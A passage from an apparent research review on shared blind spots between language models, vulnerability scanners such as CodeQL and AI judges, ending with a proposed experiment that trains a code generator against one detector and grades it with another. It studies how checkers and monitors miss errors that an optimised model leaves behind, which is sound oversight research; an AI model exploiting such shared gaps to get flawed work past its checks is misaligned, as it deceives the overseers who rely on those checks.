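Part of the contrast with the 60% on Helm comes from what the two studies counted. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, and the models had to choose the same one only once. Tan and colleagues started from all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those where the second model was right, and required the second model to give the same wrong answer every time.

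The same pair of models could produce both figures. Suppose the first model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and the second model answers 50 of those questions correctly. On 30 of the 50 it gets wrong, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, but on only 10 does it give that answer every time it is asked. The first study's measure would be 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the second study's would be 10 out of 100, or 10%.

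The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models. The second had five times as many parameters as the first and could probably answer many questions that the first could not. Free-form answers seldom match by chance, so even 9.6% may be far more than independent errors would produce.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models answer 529 numerical estimation questions and measured the errors in powers of ten. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After they removed that trend, the average errors of two models on the same question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation. Combining models of similar accuracy from different developers reduced the error by only 6.6%. A measure that requires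 identical answers would miss this overlap, because two models can err in the same direction without giving the same number.

None of these comparisons shows whether the second model would accept the first model's error when checking it. A model might find a false answer plausible even if it would never produce that answer itself. Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to recognize errors from a model's internal activity. One probe used the activity of the model that wrote the answer, and a second used the activity of another model reading it. The table gives the chance that the probes ranked a wrong trivia answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would score 50%.

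| Model that wrote the answer | Other errors, own probe | Self-consistent errors, own probe | Self-consistent errors, both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 86% | 91% |
| Mistral-12B | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 85% | 93% |

Self-consistent errors were harder to detect than other errors for every model. Adding a second model always helped, closing about 37% to 78% of that gap. In a further test on science questions, a second model from another family helped slightly more than one of similar size from the same family. This is good evidence that models' blind spots differ in part, and that a second model can reveal errors that the first gives no sign of. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, so they may pick up signals that the second model would not use if simply asked for a verdict.

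## Shared benchmarks against other explanations

Two models can share an error because they learned it from the same text, because the problem is hard, or because their developers relied on the same test problems. Code security is a good field for investigating the third cause because its researchers usually report where their test tasks came from, how they chose training data, and which scanner rules they used for grading.

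### From scanner examples to test tasks

Many later tests derive from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues. They wrote short unfinished programs that a careless completion would make insecure, and found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. The main experiment drew on the "Top 25", a yearly list of dangerous weakness types from MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. Of its 54 tasks, 28 came from CodeQL's own examples and documentation, nine from examples on MITRE's CWE pages, and 17 from the researchers themselves. They preferred CodeQL's examples because they were ready for CodeQL to grade.

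CodeQL graded 40 of the 54 tasks, including all 28 from its own material, and the researchers graded the other 14 by hand. They left out seven of the 25 weakness types. CodeQL could not detect some of these, and others, such as missing authorization, usually come from a program's overall design.

*Large Language Models for Code* (2023), which introduced SVEN, later reused these tasks but dropped the ones that needed manual grading. It also chose its nine training weakness types partly because an automated check for them existed. The hand-graded tasks covered missing authentication and badly protected passwords, among other flaws, and 48% of Copilot's programs for them were vulnerable, compared with 43% for the tasks that CodeQL graded. The benchmark thus inherited CodeQL's limits, because weaknesses that CodeQL could not check tended to drop out of the tests, and in SVEN's case out of the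 training data too.

Researchers have also used scanners to select training data directly. The SafeCoder paper, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), collected security fixes from GitHub and kept a fix only if it reduced CodeQL's alerts to zero. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave language models MITRE's descriptions of 44 weakness types and had them write programs with those flaws. They kept only the 475 of 1,560 programs in which both CodeQL and a second scanner, SonarQube, confirmed the flaw. After repairs and further checks, the pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs covered only 25 of the 44 types. Some of the rejected programs may have been harmless, but the filter also removed any program whose flaw either scanner missed.

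Li and colleagues excluded tasks based on MITRE's examples from their tests, because MITRE's pages had seeded the training data. But they adapted 36 of the 93 remaining tasks from CodeQL's examples and used CodeQL as the grader. They also tested the models on CWEval, which grades programs by running them. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 157% for CodeLlama-7B and 46% for Mistral-7B, relative to the original models. The benefit was therefore not limited to CodeQL's verdicts, although part of it may reflect better programming in general, since both models also improved on ordinary coding tasks.

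CyberSecEval has a similar history. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, wrote a detector with 189 rules, some of them in Semgrep's rule language. They used it to find insecure lines in public code, turned those lines into test prompts, and graded the models' answers with the same detector. In a check of 50 answers per programming language, it caught 79% of the insecure ones. That figure probably overstates how much insecure code the detector catches in general, because every prompt came from code in which it had already found a flaw.

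Benchmarks can also change scanners. While preparing SVEN's tests, its developers found a flaw that an official CodeQL query missed. They reported it, and CodeQL's developers fixed the query.

### CodeQL on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

This history would matter less if CodeQL did equally well on tasks with no connection to it. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used CodeQL to grade programs on tasks that mostly came from the earlier benchmarks. Of the 41 rules they used, 29 were official and 12 were written for particular tasks in those benchmarks. They then checked 40 programs by hand, 20 that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed. One of the flagged programs was harmless, and two of the passed programs were vulnerable.

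By those counts, CodeQL missed two of 21 vulnerable programs, or 9.5%. But it passed about 70% of the programs in the main test, not half. If a tenth of those were vulnerable, its miss rate there was about 20%. This estimate is based on only two misses, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

On unrelated tasks, CodeQL did far worse. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) criticized the habit of relying on CodeQL alone to judge security in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They inspected by hand a sample of programs that a SVEN-trained model had written for a different benchmark. Their results cover 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit missed 18, and a third scanner, Bearer, missed 12. An AI judge, Llama 3.3, missed none, but only because it flagged all 42 programs.

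CodeQL's miss rate rose from about 20% to 90%, as we would expect if the scanner and the older benchmarks had been developed together. Dai and colleagues had reproduced CodeQL's published results on the older tasks, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. But the generator, the tasks and the people who labelled the programs all differed between the two measurements, and any of these differences could explain much of the increase.

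One of their examples shows how much can depend on the labels. A task asked for a function that runs a backup script supplied to it and records the result. The generated program contained this line:

`result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`

CodeQL reported nothing, even with its extended rules for command injection. Dai and colleagues count this as a miss because the program never checks the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script, and whether that is dangerous depends on who can choose the script, which the function alone does not show. A tool that looks for a path from an attacker to a dangerous operation may find no attacker here, whatever benchmark its developers used.

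These figures also cannot show whether the scanners share blind spots. If CodeQL misses 19 of 21 flaws and Bandit misses 18, at least 16 must get past both, and the expected number would be 16.3 if their misses were independent.

### What scanners look for

Scanners could also overlap because their developers work on the same few problems. The survey *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* found that the 246 analyzers it reviewed cover 161 weakness types in total but only 2.75 each on average. Fifty-two look for exposure of sensitive information, 44 for injection and 40 for memory access outside a buffer. Only 12 look for improper access control, the broad category that includes missing authorization checks.

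This concentration would leave many tools with the same gaps, but it is not clear that a shared benchmark caused it. Most of the tools' developers tested them on small benchmarks of their own. The tools also have other things in common. Of the tools in the survey, 191 track how data moves through a program, and 62 papers describe tools that build on or extend other analyzers. The survey covers published research, so commercial scanners may differ.

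### Four explanations and their predictions

The possible causes would lead to different results if researchers changed only one part of the system. The table assumes that only one cause is at work.

| Cause of the overlap | Develop the gate on another benchmark | Use models from another family | Check by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks | Overlap falls | No change | No change if the benchmark stays the same |
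| Shared pretraining text | No change | Overlap falls if the text differs | Overlap falls if the method does not learn from text |
| Errors that are hard for any method | No change | No change | No change |
| Limits of one technique | No change | No change | Overlap falls |

The prediction about checking methods has the most support. In Yang's tests, an AI judge shared far fewer misses with text-matching rules than with another AI judge. Blain and Noiseux found that language models recognized most of the arithmetic flaws that six scanners had missed, so those flaws are not hard for every method. However, a different method usually comes with different developers, training data and benchmarks, and these studies changed all of these at once.

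Changing the model family has given mixed results. It made little difference to Kohli's panel of judges, but reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment shared fewer errors when their pretraining differed. Changing the family is also a weak test of the pretraining explanation, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. That text may include the benchmarks. In *LLMSecCode* (2024), Bandit and CodeQL grade programs written for SecurityEval, a set of 130 Python tasks. Dai and colleagues warn that models may already have seen the MITRE example code those tasks come from.

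Difficulty explains part of the overlap between Yang's AI judges. It probably also explains why nearly every checker in Zhou and colleagues' study had more trouble with errors from stronger generators.

Researchers have tested the benchmark explanation only in part. Karne's experiment with OR-Bench showed that one public dataset can give a classifier a blind spot, but Karne did not train a chat model on the same data. Sun and colleagues tested the generator's side by using several methods to make six models write safer code, based on SVEN's examples of nine weakness types. They then tested the models on those types and 17 others. Two of the methods, DINM and UltraEdit, directly change a small part of a model's parameters, while a third, CoSec, uses a second model to steer the first as it writes. The table shows the average share of programs that CodeQL passed.

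| Method | Nine types in the training data | 17 other types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| DINM | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| UltraEdit | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| CoSec | 71.2% | 57.5% |

DINM's gain fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 on the new types, as the benchmark explanation predicts, but CoSec's rose from 0.6 to 2.5. UltraEdit's gain on the new types came entirely from two of the six models, and the other four barely changed or got slightly worse. What a model learns from a benchmark can carry over to weaknesses the benchmark leaves out, but not reliably. CodeQL graded both sets, so the results don't show whether a gate developed on other material would have caught the remaining flaws.

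### A crossed experiment

A decisive test would vary the benchmark behind the filter and the benchmark behind the gate separately, which none of the studies above does. Existing scanners are poorly suited to this test because CodeQL and Semgrep differ in their rules and methods as well as their histories. Learned vulnerability detectors, like the one that supplied SecCoderX's reward, would work better because researchers can control the detectors' training data.

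The experiment would use two benchmarks, A and B, each missing a weakness type that the other includes. Researchers would train two detectors separately on each benchmark, one as a filter and one as a gate, because using the same detector for both would show only that it misses the same errors twice. All four detectors would start from the same base model to keep the pretraining text and the technique constant. The researchers would then set the thresholds so that all four had the same average recall (the share of faulty programs they catch) and the same rate of false alarms.

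Next, they would make three copies of one generator. They would train the first against filter A, train the second against filter B with the same tasks and amount of training, and leave the third untrained. Both filters would judge every program from all three copies. They would then use a reference check independent of both benchmarks, such as working exploits combined with expert review, to find the errors, including those that both filters had passed. This check would also have to confirm that the programs work.

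Suppose the untrained copy makes 100 errors. Twenty are of a type that benchmark A leaves out, 20 are of a type that B leaves out, and 60 are of types that both include. Each detector misses 90% of the errors its own benchmark leaves out and 15% of the rest, so each gate misses 30 of the 100. Training against filter A removes four fifths of the errors of the types A includes, but none of the type it leaves out. That leaves 36 errors, including 20 of the type missing from A. Training against filter B has the same effect with A and B swapped. These invented numbers produce the following miss rates.

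| Source of the errors | Gate A misses | Gate B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained against filter A | 57% | 23% |
| Copy trained against filter B | 23% | 57% |
| Untrained copy | 30% | 30% |

Each gate does worse than before on errors that remained after training on its own benchmark, and better on errors that remained after training on the other one. The benchmark effect, which is the difference between the two kinds of pairing, is about 33 percentage points.

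Now suppose the benchmarks make no difference, and errors vary only in difficulty. Twenty of the 100 errors are hard, and every detector misses 90% of these and 15% of the easy ones. Each gate again misses 30 of the untrained copy's errors. Training against either filter removes four fifths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. Each gate then misses 57% of each trained copy's remaining errors.

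With only filter A and gate A, the miss rate would rise from 30% to 57% in both cases, so researchers could not tell them apart. Adding gate B distinguishes the cases, because gate B misses 23% of the remaining errors in the first and 57% in the second.

The untrained copy controls for difficulty because neither filter has shaped its errors. If both gates often miss a type of error in the untrained copy's programs, that type is hard for detectors of this kind. If only gate A misses it, the cause is probably benchmark A. The untrained copy also shows whether the gates were equally good detectors to begin with. Without it, a low miss rate for gate B could mean that gate B was the better detector.

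Researchers could run part of the experiment without training a generator, by passing the untrained copy's programs through filter A and giving the survivors to both gates. In the first example, gate A would miss 60% of the surviving errors and gate B would miss 22.5%. This version tests only selection, and optimisation might leave a different mix of errors.

If the gates disagree on about 40% of the errors, roughly 150 errors from each trained copy, all on different tasks, would be enough to detect a benchmark effect of 10 points. The researchers should repeat the training several times with different random seeds, because a loophole may turn up in one run but not in another.

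Further gates could test the other explanations. A gate developed on benchmark A could run the programs instead of reading them. If it caught most of the errors that gate A missed, the technique would be the more likely cause. If it missed them too, the cause would more likely be the benchmark or difficulty. Testing the pretraining explanation would require detectors whose base models were pretrained on different code, which is harder to arrange.

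The result would also depend on how much benchmarks A and B differ. If both came from CodeQL's examples and MITRE's pages, as many existing benchmarks do, the gates might do equally well on both trained copies because A and B were nearly the same.
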